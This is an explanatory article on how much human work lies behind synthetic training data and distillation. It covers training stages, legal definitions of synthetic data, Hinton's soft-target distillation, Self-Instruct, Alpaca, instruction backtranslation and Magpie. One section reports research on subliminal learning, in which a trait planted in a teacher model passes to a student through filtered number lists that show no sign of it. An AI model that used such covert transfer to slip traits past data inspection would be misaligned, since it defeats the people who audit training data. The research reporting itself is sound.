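# How Much Human Data Is Hidden in Distillation and Synthetic Training Data

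## What is synthetic data, and where does human work enter it?

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model or a program. Human data is text, code, labels or demonstrations that people produced, whether a developer found them on the web or paid for them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both, and the synthetic part has grown fast. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an Nvidia researcher, traces this growth in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). The training set for Microsoft's 2023 Phi-1 model had about 7 billion tokens, including both human-written and synthetic text. Nemotron-CC, a training corpus from 2024, has 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens alone.

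One reason for the growth is that human text is finite. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reproduces a projection by Villalobos and colleagues in which the median year for developers to use up the public stock of human text is 2028. That limit may matter less if models can write their own training text, but how much less depends on what went into those models.

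### The stages of training

Training starts from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, hold random values. Large models have more than a trillion of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Formally, training adjusts the parameters Θ to maximise

Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

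where uᵢ is the i-th token and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. Nobody has to label anything, because the next word on the page serves as the right answer. Textbooks therefore describe pretraining as needing no human annotation, which is correct but easy to misread: on an ordinary web page, a person chose that next word.

SmolLM3, a small open model, was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, both required by European law, list Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text data, the highest range on the form. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

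Instruction tuning, also called supervised finetuning, trains the model on requests paired with good responses, using much less data than pretraining. The textbook's examples include data written by people, by models, and by both. People wrote all of Natural Instructions, which covers 61 tasks with 193,000 examples. WildChat consists of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT, so a person wrote one side of each and a model wrote the other. OpenThoughts contains step-by-step reasoning from stronger models.

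The next stage is training on human preferences. In the standard version, people compare answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushes the main model towards answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. Developers can also replace the human judges with a stronger model, which reduces the annotation work but brings in whatever human judgments shaped that model.

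Reinforcement learning is also used where answers can be checked, mainly in mathematics and programming. The data consists of problems and a way to check answers, with no worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a checker marks each attempt right (+1) or wrong (−1), and training favours the attempts that scored better than the rest of the group. The model produces the solutions itself, but the problems and the checker still have to be supplied.

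Not every developer follows this order, and the boundaries between stages aren't always clear. Tramel describes work that moved reasoning examples into pretraining, which made later tuning more effective.

### Teachers, students, seeds and verifiers

When one model is trained on another's output, researchers call the model being trained the student and the other the teacher. Distillation means training the student on the teacher's probabilities or on text the teacher wrote. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other words were likely. Imitation is the narrower case in which the teacher is proprietary and the student's developer sees only its text answers, not its weights or probabilities. Most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models this way. A model can also be its own teacher, in which case it is trained on a selection of its own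 output.

A seed is a human-written example, document or question that a pipeline uses to generate more data. A verifier is used to check whether a generated answer is right. It can be an answer key, software tests, a proof checker, or another model that grades the answer.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a loop. A generator turns a small set of seeds into a large raw pool, a curation step discards much of it, and a model trains on the rest. That model can then serve as the next generator.

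### Three different things called synthetic

The word covers at least three kinds of data, and they owe very different amounts to people.

A model can write synthetic data from a prompt alone. A developer asks for, say, a textbook chapter on photosynthesis, and the model supplies the facts, structure and wording from its own parameters. Phi-1's developers made the synthetic part of its training text this way, and an open project called Cosmopedia used the same approach to generate 25 billion tokens. Tramel doubts that this approach can produce the trillions of tokens that large models need, because somebody has to list what a model ought to know, and that list is endless.

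Rephrasing starts from an existing document instead. In Tramel's example, the source sentence states that California generated about 285 TWh of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it solar. The rewrite changes the word order and gives the figures as "roughly 285 terawatt-hours" and "close to 20%". A model wrote the new sentence, but the place, the year and both quantities come from the original, so counting such text as machine-made is accurate only for the wording.

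Synthetic data can also come from a program with no language model in it. A twenty-line script can pick two random numbers, insert them into a sentence about apples, and compute the sum. It can produce a billion correct examples without any training on human text. But a person still wrote the sentence templates and the rules, and every example is limited to what they allow.

Lawmakers draw the boundaries differently. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission uses the synthetic data heading only for training directly on another AI model's outputs, especially through distillation. This excludes the apple script and the use of AI to clean or enrich a dataset, for instance by writing descriptions of images. Rephrased web pages are hard to classify because they are clearly a model's output, but a developer might argue that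 they are enriched originals.

California's AB 2013, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces in full, instead defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition always requires some starting data. Rephrasing existing text fits it well, but a textbook chapter written from a bare prompt fits only if the prompt counts as seed data.

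Anthropic lists speech-to-text models, along with language models, among the sources of its synthetic data. When these models transcribe a recording of a person talking, the words are that person's, but they still count as synthetic data on the form.

Neither set of rules requires a company to disclose what share of its training data is synthetic. The Commission requires the total size in one of three very broad bands and explicitly does not require the mix of sources. California requires developers to disclose whether they use synthetic data generation. The public filings therefore show that both human and synthetic data were used, but readers can't work out the proportions from them.

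### One maths question and six places for people

An invented example shows where the human work sits. Suppose a company wants its small model to get better at school mathematics. It starts from a question that a schoolteacher once wrote: a train carries 240 passengers, a quarter of them get off and 35 others get on, so how many are aboard? A large teacher model reads this and produces something new:

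*A library has 360 novels on its shelves. Readers borrow a third of them, and the library buys 45 more. How many novels are on the shelves now? A third of 360 is 120. 360 − 120 = 240. 240 + 45 = 285.*

No person typed any of that. People could nonetheless have contributed at six points on the way.

1. The teacher's pretraining text. The model can write a plausible library problem because its corpus contained a great many word problems, along with ordinary prose in which libraries lend books and buy new ones. People wrote nearly all of the older material of this sort.

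2. The teacher's labels and demonstrations. A base model that receives the train question might simply carry on with question 2 of the exam. It answers with a tidy problem and numbered steps because people wrote model answers for it to copy, or ranked its attempts, or did this for an earlier model whose output it learned from.

3. The seeds and prompts. The schoolteacher's question is one human input. The instruction to change the setting, keep the difficulty and show the working is another, and an engineer probably rewrote it several times. Nvidia built a real dataset along similar lines, which Tramel illustrates with chemistry. A passage about a reaction inspires a hard question, and a model then answers the question without seeing the passage, so that it has to reason instead of copying. The set has 9 million examples across eight scientific and technical domains.

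4. The verifier. Say the teacher solves the library problem four times and gets 285 three times and 165 once, having added the 45 new novels to the 120 on loan. For the train question the schoolteacher's answer key would settle it. Nobody wrote a key for the library question, so the company needs a substitute. A calculator program would do, and so would a grading model, which has a human history of its own. Taking the majority answer needs no further human work, though the majority can be wrong. In programming, a method called CURE goes further and trains a model to write code and tests together, with no correct reference code to learn from.

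5. The filter that selects examples. A correct example may still be useless, for instance if the pool already holds nine hundred library problems. Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual steps: removing near-duplicates, discarding text that a reference model finds improbable, checking the format, and keeping what a reward model or a judge model scores highly. Most of this runs automatically, but someone chose the thresholds, and reward models commonly learn from human comparisons. Sometimes people do the selecting themselves. For WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a model proposed difficult examples and human annotators filtered and relabelled them.

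6. The student's own pretraining text. The small model does not meet the library problem as a blank network. It is normally a base model that has already processed a vast amount of text and can make sense of "a third of them". What it gains from the example is practice in setting out and solving such problems. Only a student that trains from scratch on synthetic text lacks this help.

Few pipelines use all six equally, and some omit one or two. The apple script has no teacher, so the first two don't apply. More automatic checking reduces the fourth.

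The human contribution is harder to see when developers train one model on another's output. OpenAI generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models, each of which had its own pretraining corpus and tuning. Under "model dependencies", OpenAI could still correctly write that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, because the Commission uses that field for models built by altering another one. Developers report the use of another model's text under a different heading.

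A dataset can therefore contain no human-written tokens and still depend on people at all six points, so the label "synthetic" may be a poor guide to how far AI progress has moved beyond what people supply. It matters a great deal whether a method reuses existing human data or needs people to produce more. In the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) had a model generate extra pretraining data from a fixed amount of human text, without an instruction-tuned teacher, so the method needed no new human writing. OpenAI, by contrast, worked with experienced professionals to create new examples of knowledge work for GPT-6 Astra. The human share also depends on how it is counted. The library problem is 0% human if each token is attributed to its immediate writer, human or model, but entirely dependent on human data if the data it was derived from also counts. Two other measures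 are how much ability is lost when one input is removed and how much new human work the next improvement takes.

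## What does a student model receive from its teacher?

The student receives the library problem as a few lines of text. A developer with full access to the teacher can also pass on the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed how to train a student on these probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress large, slow image and speech models into small ones, and developers now use the same method on language models.

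### Training on probabilities

A network's last layer gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. At T = 1, a well-trained teacher often gives every wrong answer a probability near zero, so the wrong answers barely affect training. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so the differences among the wrong answers become large enough to learn from.

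1. The developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, the transfer set, at a high temperature and records its probabilities. These are the soft targets.
2. The student processes the same inputs at the same temperature, and training brings its probabilities closer to the soft targets.
3. Where correct labels exist, the student also trains on those at T = 1, usually with a lower weight.
4. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

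With pᵢ for the teacher's soft targets, c for the correct label and w for the weight on the teacher, the student's loss is

L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log q_c)

where the first term uses the high temperature and the second uses T = 1. The factor T² is there because the training signal from soft targets shrinks roughly as 1/T², and without it any change of temperature would also change the balance between teacher and labels.

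A small example shows what the probabilities add. Hinton and colleagues remark that a model may occasionally mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose, then, that a teacher has three possible answers: car, truck and carrot. It gives a photo of a big estate car the logits 8, 4 and −2, and a photo of a small orange car the logits 8, 0 and 2. (The numbers are invented.)

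| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label, either photo | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estate car, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00004 |
| Estate car, T = 4 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| Orange car, T = 1 | 0.997 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Orange car, T = 4 | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.164 |

The two photos have the same label but different soft targets. Suppose a student starts with a probability of one third for each answer. Training on the label lowers its truck and carrot scores equally. Training on the estate car's soft targets lowers the carrot score about three and a half times as much as the truck score, because the change in each score is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's (0.333 − 0.057 for carrot, 0.333 − 0.254 for truck). The student therefore learns something about trucks and carrots from a photo of a car, and the teacher learned it from other photos that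 people had labelled.

Training on a teacher's outputs can greatly reduce a student's errors. Hinton and colleagues trained a big network on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images, and it made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, but 74 when it also had to match the big network's soft targets at T = 20. The smaller network gained much of the benefit of the big network's training on slightly shifted copies of the images, even though it wasn't trained on those copies itself.

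### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student could learn about the shape of a 3 only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits, such as a 2 or an 8 that resembled one.

The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, or about 87%. It made most of its mistakes because training had made its bias for "3", a constant added to that answer's score, much too low. Raising this bias by 3.5 reduced the errors on threes to 14, which is 98.6% correct.

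The correction depended on human labels, because the researchers used the test labels to find that 3.5 gave the best overall result on the test set. But one number holds too little information to specify what a 3 looks like. In a harsher version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, and the student misclassified 47.3% of all test digits, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

This task was small and easy by today's standards, but it is a very clean case of human labels reaching a student only through its teacher. People had labelled thousands of threes, but the transfer set contained none.

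### Training on sampled text

For a language model the possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them, and the teacher produces a fresh set of probabilities at each position. Storing or transmitting all of these is expensive, so many students train on the text alone. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write the objective as choosing the student's parameters θ to maximise

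E[log p_θ(ŷ | x)]

where x is a prompt and ŷ is the teacher's answer to it. This is essentially the pretraining objective, with the teacher's next token in the place where a person's used to be.

The two methods are closely related. If a teacher draws its answers at random according to its probabilities at T = 1, the average loss over many draws equals the loss on the probabilities. But learning from single answers can take many draws. For the estate car, the teacher would answer "truck" about 18 times in a thousand and "carrot" about once in 22,000, so a student would need a very long list of answers to learn how the two compare. In ordinary text the same context rarely comes up twice, so the student usually gets one draw for each. This limit applies to anyone who trains a model to imitate ChatGPT from its answers.

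Text sampled from a teacher passes on more than its subject matter. Shimabucoro and colleagues had two models, LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, answer 52,000 everyday prompts, and finetuned three students on the answers. In some teacher-student pairs, the student's own answers more than doubled in length. When the students judged other models' answers, those taught by another model also agreed with that model more often, by up to 13.2%. However, some students moved away from the teacher on measures of social bias, and the base model still mattered more to a student's preferences than the data did.

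### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could pick up its teacher's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. They called the effect subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, including Qwen2.5-7B.

1. The teacher receives an instruction that it loves, say, wolves. It then gets requests to continue lists such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with random three-digit numbers.
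2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and 10,000 examples remain.
3. A fresh copy of the same model trains on these examples without the instruction about wolves.
4. The researchers put 50 differently worded questions about the trait to this student, 100 times each.

Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training, 50.4% did in the best setting with Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation), but only 12.9% did when the researchers removed that prompt at test time. The effect also depended on the training method. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters, so they called it a fragile artefact.

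Later evidence doesn't support the broader version of that conclusion. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, while training all its parameters. The effect seems to occur without LoRA, though its size varies greatly with the set-up.

Part of the signal in the numbers is simply how often the teacher uses each one. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched the biased teacher's number frequencies but had no pattern from one number to the next. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so something about the order or the prompts must matter in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write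 different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the effect.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

In the original experiments, the preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues recount in *Beyond Owls* (2026). Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the direction in which training moves the parameters. Here is a simplified version of their argument.

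Let θ be the parameters that both models start from, and θ + Δ the teacher's parameters once it has the trait. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on any input differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of the outputs to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs, with step size η, moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

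Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This holds whether the input is a question about owls, a list of numbers or random noise. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because it has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ.

The proof covers one small training step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies a whole training run on handwritten digits. Its networks had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to read digits using the first ten. The student started from the same random parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of noise. It saw no digits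 in training, whereas the missing-digit student had seen nine of the ten. It still read about 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%.

At a typical step, the direction that matched the spare outputs and the direction that improved digit reading were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical). But the overlap was positive on 78% of steps, and it accumulated over training. When the researchers subtracted the overlapping part at each step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its digit-reading accuracy fell to 10.14%.

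A shared start is a large advantage but not a strict requirement. Tang and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their starting parameters, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. When students were trained on number lists from a teacher built on the same model, 97% ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student. When the teacher's model had both a different start and a different data order, 19% did. Among the students that beat every control, the probability of the target animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points with the same model and 0.8 with the fully different one.

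When the student wrote ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities at each position, the preference passed between different models about as readily as between identical ones. The student could learn directly from the probabilities of animal words, even though the text contained no such words, and the transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues left them out of the loss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, so richer text may also help.

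#### Skills as well as preferences

A favourite animal is a very simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills also pass from teacher to student. They finetuned a teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 general instructions. A filter removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting, while a control student trained on the untuned model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When training changed only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

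The student could already count letters a little, so the training may mostly have strengthened an existing skill. To test a skill the student could not already have had, the researchers invented an arbitrary function, a small random network that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the function, and its answers then explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities over unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted directly to the examples. A student trained on sampled tokens learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variation.

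In all these experiments, researchers planted one trait on purpose and then looked for it, usually with teacher and student built from the same model. The results therefore don't show how much passes unnoticed in a commercial pipeline. They do suggest that human influence is hard to identify fully by reading the data. If a teacher learned a skill from people's demonstrations, a student could acquire part of it from text on other subjects. But what a student inherits from its teacher need not come from people, as the random function shows.

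### Tracing a student's sentences

Another approach is to identify which sentences in a finished student's output came from the teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026), Liu, Yan and colleagues did this for models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from a stronger model. They gave the distilled students new problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then split the answers into sentences and fed them back through the teacher and through the student before and after distillation.

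The researchers computed the probability each model assigns to a sentence as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so that length alone doesn't lower the score. They then compared the three values using two thresholds: α, a difference small enough to ignore, and β, a difference large enough to count. The figures below are invented, and β is 0.1.

| Category | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Rule |
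|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | All three within α of each other |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Teacher above the original student by more than β |
| Student | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Original student above the teacher by more than β |
| Boosted | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 | Teacher and original student close, distilled student different |

Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the answers analyse the question and plan an approach. In two students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers. A third student, LIMO-v2, trained on only 800 examples, had more boosted sentences in the later parts of its correct answers. Distillation can evidently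 strengthen a student's existing habits, whether good or bad.

Those are correlations, and a student's answers may simply resemble its teacher's more closely on problems that are easy for the student. Liu and colleagues therefore used the categories to select training data. From several answers by the same teacher to each question, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four pairings of teacher and student, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with a random choice. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that teacher sentences contribute to the student's performance.

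The boosted sentences matter for counting human data because they draw largely on the student's own pretraining, which for these models included a great deal of human writing. The student could already produce these sentences before it was trained on the teacher's text, and distillation only made them more likely. The method also can't trace sentences past the models to the people whose writing they learned from. It attributes a sentence to the teacher when the teacher assigns it a much higher probability, but both models may have learned from the same web pages.

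### What information theory limits

Information theory gives a ceiling on how much generated text can reveal about the human corpus behind it. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Suppose a teacher learns from a human corpus and then writes text, and the corpus affects the text in no other way. The data-processing inequality then states that

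I(human; generated) ≤ I(human; teacher)

Given the teacher's parameters, the text adds no information about the corpus, so the teacher and the text together contain exactly as much information about it as the teacher alone. The text alone can't contain more than the two together, so it can't contain more than the teacher.

For example, suppose one page in the teacher's training corpus gave a village's 1911 population as 412, but training left no trace of that figure in the teacher. Even if the teacher wrote a million pages about the village, a student trained on all of them could not learn the figure from them.

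Many pipelines break the condition that the corpus has no other route to the student. A model that rephrases a web page receives the page as input, so the village's population can pass straight into the new text. Human-written seeds and answer keys also add information from outside the teacher, and a verifier that rejects wrong answers may do so too. The student has usually been pretrained as well, so the generated text is only one of its sources.

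Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, analyse the process from the seeds onwards. A few human examples become a prompt, and the model turns the prompt into a much larger dataset. They define the information gain ΔI as the information in the model's output minus the part that the prompt accounts for. Learning normally squeezes information through a bottleneck, and here the generating model adds some, so they call the effect a reverse bottleneck. With the constants collected into C and K, their bound on the student's expected error is

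error ≤ C(D₁ + D₂) + K √[(−ΔI + B + H + δ) / n]

D₁ is the distance between the real task and what the generating model tends to write, and D₂ is the distance between those outputs and the final dataset. B measures how much the student's parameters retain about the prompt and the generating model. H is the entropy of the generating model's contribution, δ covers losses from prompting and filtering, and n is the number of examples. Other things being equal, more information from the generating model lowers the bound.

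This is compatible with the data-processing inequality because Gan and Liu use a different starting point: they start from the seeds and count whatever the model adds as a gain. Much of that addition presumably came from the model's pretraining corpus, so it is mostly human information that already existed. The bound is also weak evidence about practice. ΔI includes anything the prompt doesn't determine, including mistakes, and a lower upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error. Gan and Liu tested the theory only on simulated mixtures of bell curves, not on language models.

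The inequality does not limit how useful the generated text can be. A 600-digit number that is the product of two primes fully determines those primes, so a message listing them adds no information by Shannon's standard measure. The message would still be very useful to anyone without the enormous computing power needed to factor the number. Similarly, a teacher can work through a long calculation and write down the steps. The student then gets the result with a fraction of the computation, although the steps add no information about the corpus.

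Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a measure that takes the learner's computing budget into account. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit t, and choose the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that learner.

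A good random-number generator illustrates the difference. It stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits, but by Shannon's measure, the string contains no more information than the key. A learner with limited time can't find the pattern, so to that learner the string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. By contrast, computation alone produces something to learn in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Running the rules produces recognisable objects that move and collide, and a learner that can't simulate every cell benefits from learning how those objects behave.

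By this account, a teacher's text can be more useful to a student than the documents the teacher learned from. How much more has to be measured, and researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and measuring the area under its loss curve above the final loss. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. Epiplexity also doesn't show where a pattern came from, since the value is the same whether a person wrote the pattern or a program computed it.

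## How much human work sits behind self-generated instructions and labels?

At first, people wrote both the requests and the responses for instruction tuning. This is slow and expensive, and people tend to invent familiar tasks. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes an "almost annotation-free" method in which GPT-3 wrote its own instruction data, apart from 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand.

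### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Each of these seed tasks has an instruction and one worked example. In 25 of them, the answer comes from a short list of labels, as in deciding whether an email is a promotion. The other 150 need a freer answer, such as an email turning down a job offer. The pipeline has five steps.

1. A program draws eight instructions at random from a pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. It lists them as tasks 1 to 8, and GPT-3 continues the list from task 9.
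2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task. The prompt for this step shows it 31 of the hand-written instructions with the correct answers.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction, again with seed tasks as models. It normally writes the input first and then the answer. For classification it starts from the label, because otherwise the examples were lopsided. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
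4. A filter drops instructions that resemble one already in the pool, instructions that mention images or graphs, and examples that repeat or contradict each other. The surviving instructions join the pool.
5. The researchers finetune GPT-3 on the result.

The filter measures resemblance with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

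ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

and the filter rejects anything at 0.7 or above. One seed reads "Rank these countries by their population." A new instruction to rank these *cities* by their population would share five of six words, score 10/12 = 0.83 and fail. "List the countries with the largest population" shares only two words in order, scores 4/13 = 0.31 and passes, although it asks for almost the same thing. The filter enforces variety of wording more than variety of tasks.

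The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, or about 300 instructions per seed. Throughout the run, six of the eight instructions in each prompt came from the 175 tasks written by people. So few tasks could produce so many instructions partly because there are about 37 billion ways to choose six from 175. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

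Wang and colleagues then tested the finetuned model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks. They compared the model's answers with reference answers using ROUGE-L, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0's training data, with human-written prompts | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
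| InstructGPT (first version) | OpenAI's private user data and human annotations | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | The benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct and the benchmark's training tasks | 51.6 |

The 33.1-point gain exaggerates how much GPT-3 learned. Before finetuning, the model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have, so it scored badly even on tasks it may have had the knowledge to do. The improvement on this benchmark also levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions. This suggests the data mostly taught GPT-3 to apply abilities it already had from pretraining on human text. No other model could have supplied those abilities, because GPT-3 was both the teacher and the student.

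The researchers also checked whether the seeds overlapped with the tests. For each seed, they found the most similar test instruction. The average ROUGE-L was 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for a second test of 252 everyday requests that some of the researchers wrote. One instruction, "answer the following question", appeared in both sets, but the questions after it were different. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results. However, word overlap is a narrow measure, as the population example shows. People from the same laboratory also wrote both the seeds and the everyday requests, so they may well have had similar ideas about what a user wants.

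### Alpaca's line of descent

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model finetuned on 52,000 generated examples. They started from the same 175 seeds as Self-Instruct but generated the examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. This changes the human contribution a great deal, because text-davinci-003 had already learned from people how to answer requests, while the GPT-3 model in Self-Instruct had no instruction tuning.

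*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) says that text-davinci-003 was tuned on human-written instructions, human-written answers, model responses and human preferences. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, so they also depend on the contractors who wrote demonstrations and ranked answers for OpenAI, and on the web text used to train GPT-3. Alpaca's instructions also depend on the 175 seeds.

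OpenAI has not published the training data for text-davinci-003. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes the labelled data for earlier models in the same family, but this is only a proxy, and Wang and colleagues found even InstructGPT's construction "quite opaque". Figures for other chat models give some idea of how much annotation developers used at the time. Li and colleagues count 161,000 annotated examples used for a model from Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations, and 1.4 million for Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

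An experiment in *Self-Instruct* gives a rough idea of what the generator's human training adds. Wang and colleagues kept their generated instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 finetuned on the new answers did 10% better in human evaluation than GPT-3 finetuned on the original ones. Both versions used the same seeds, so the seeds can't explain the difference. OpenAI's human labels probably explain much of it, but text-davinci-003 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways.

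### Replacing the hand-written seeds

Later methods reduced the hand-written part further, or removed it, by drawing on human data elsewhere.

#### Instruction backtranslation

Li and colleagues reversed the usual order. They treated existing web text as the answer and had a model guess the question.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with 3,200 pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, using only answers that human raters had ranked best. The researchers finetuned one LLaMA model on these pairs to answer instructions and another to predict the instruction from an answer. The second model wrote instructions for about 502,000 passages of web text, and the first rated each resulting pair on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained an improved model on the best pairs and used it to repeat the rating, which left 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

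This removes the need for people to write tens of thousands of instructions or match them with answers, but the answers are still human writing from web pages. In the selected pairs, an answer averages 1,663 characters and an instruction 115, so people wrote about 94% of the text.

Training on all the web pairs brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The selected pairs did help, but on their own they were no better than seed data. Combining the selected pairs with the seed data worked much better than using either alone. The model learned from the seeds how an assistant should respond, and the web text probably broadened the range of subjects.

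With 65 billion parameters, the resulting model beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size that used about 9,000 Open Assistant examples and no web pairs, won 71.8%. Ordinary web pages had evidently made up for several thousand annotated examples, but the first model's 70-billion-parameter version still won fewer comparisons (87.9%) than Llama 2 Chat (92.7%), which used 1.4 million annotated examples.

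#### Magpie

Magpie, a method that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no seeds. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, which includes a marker that opens the user's turn. Magpie sends a model only the template up to and including that marker. Because the model works by continuing text, it writes something a user might plausibly ask. Magpie then submits this request in the normal way and records the answer.

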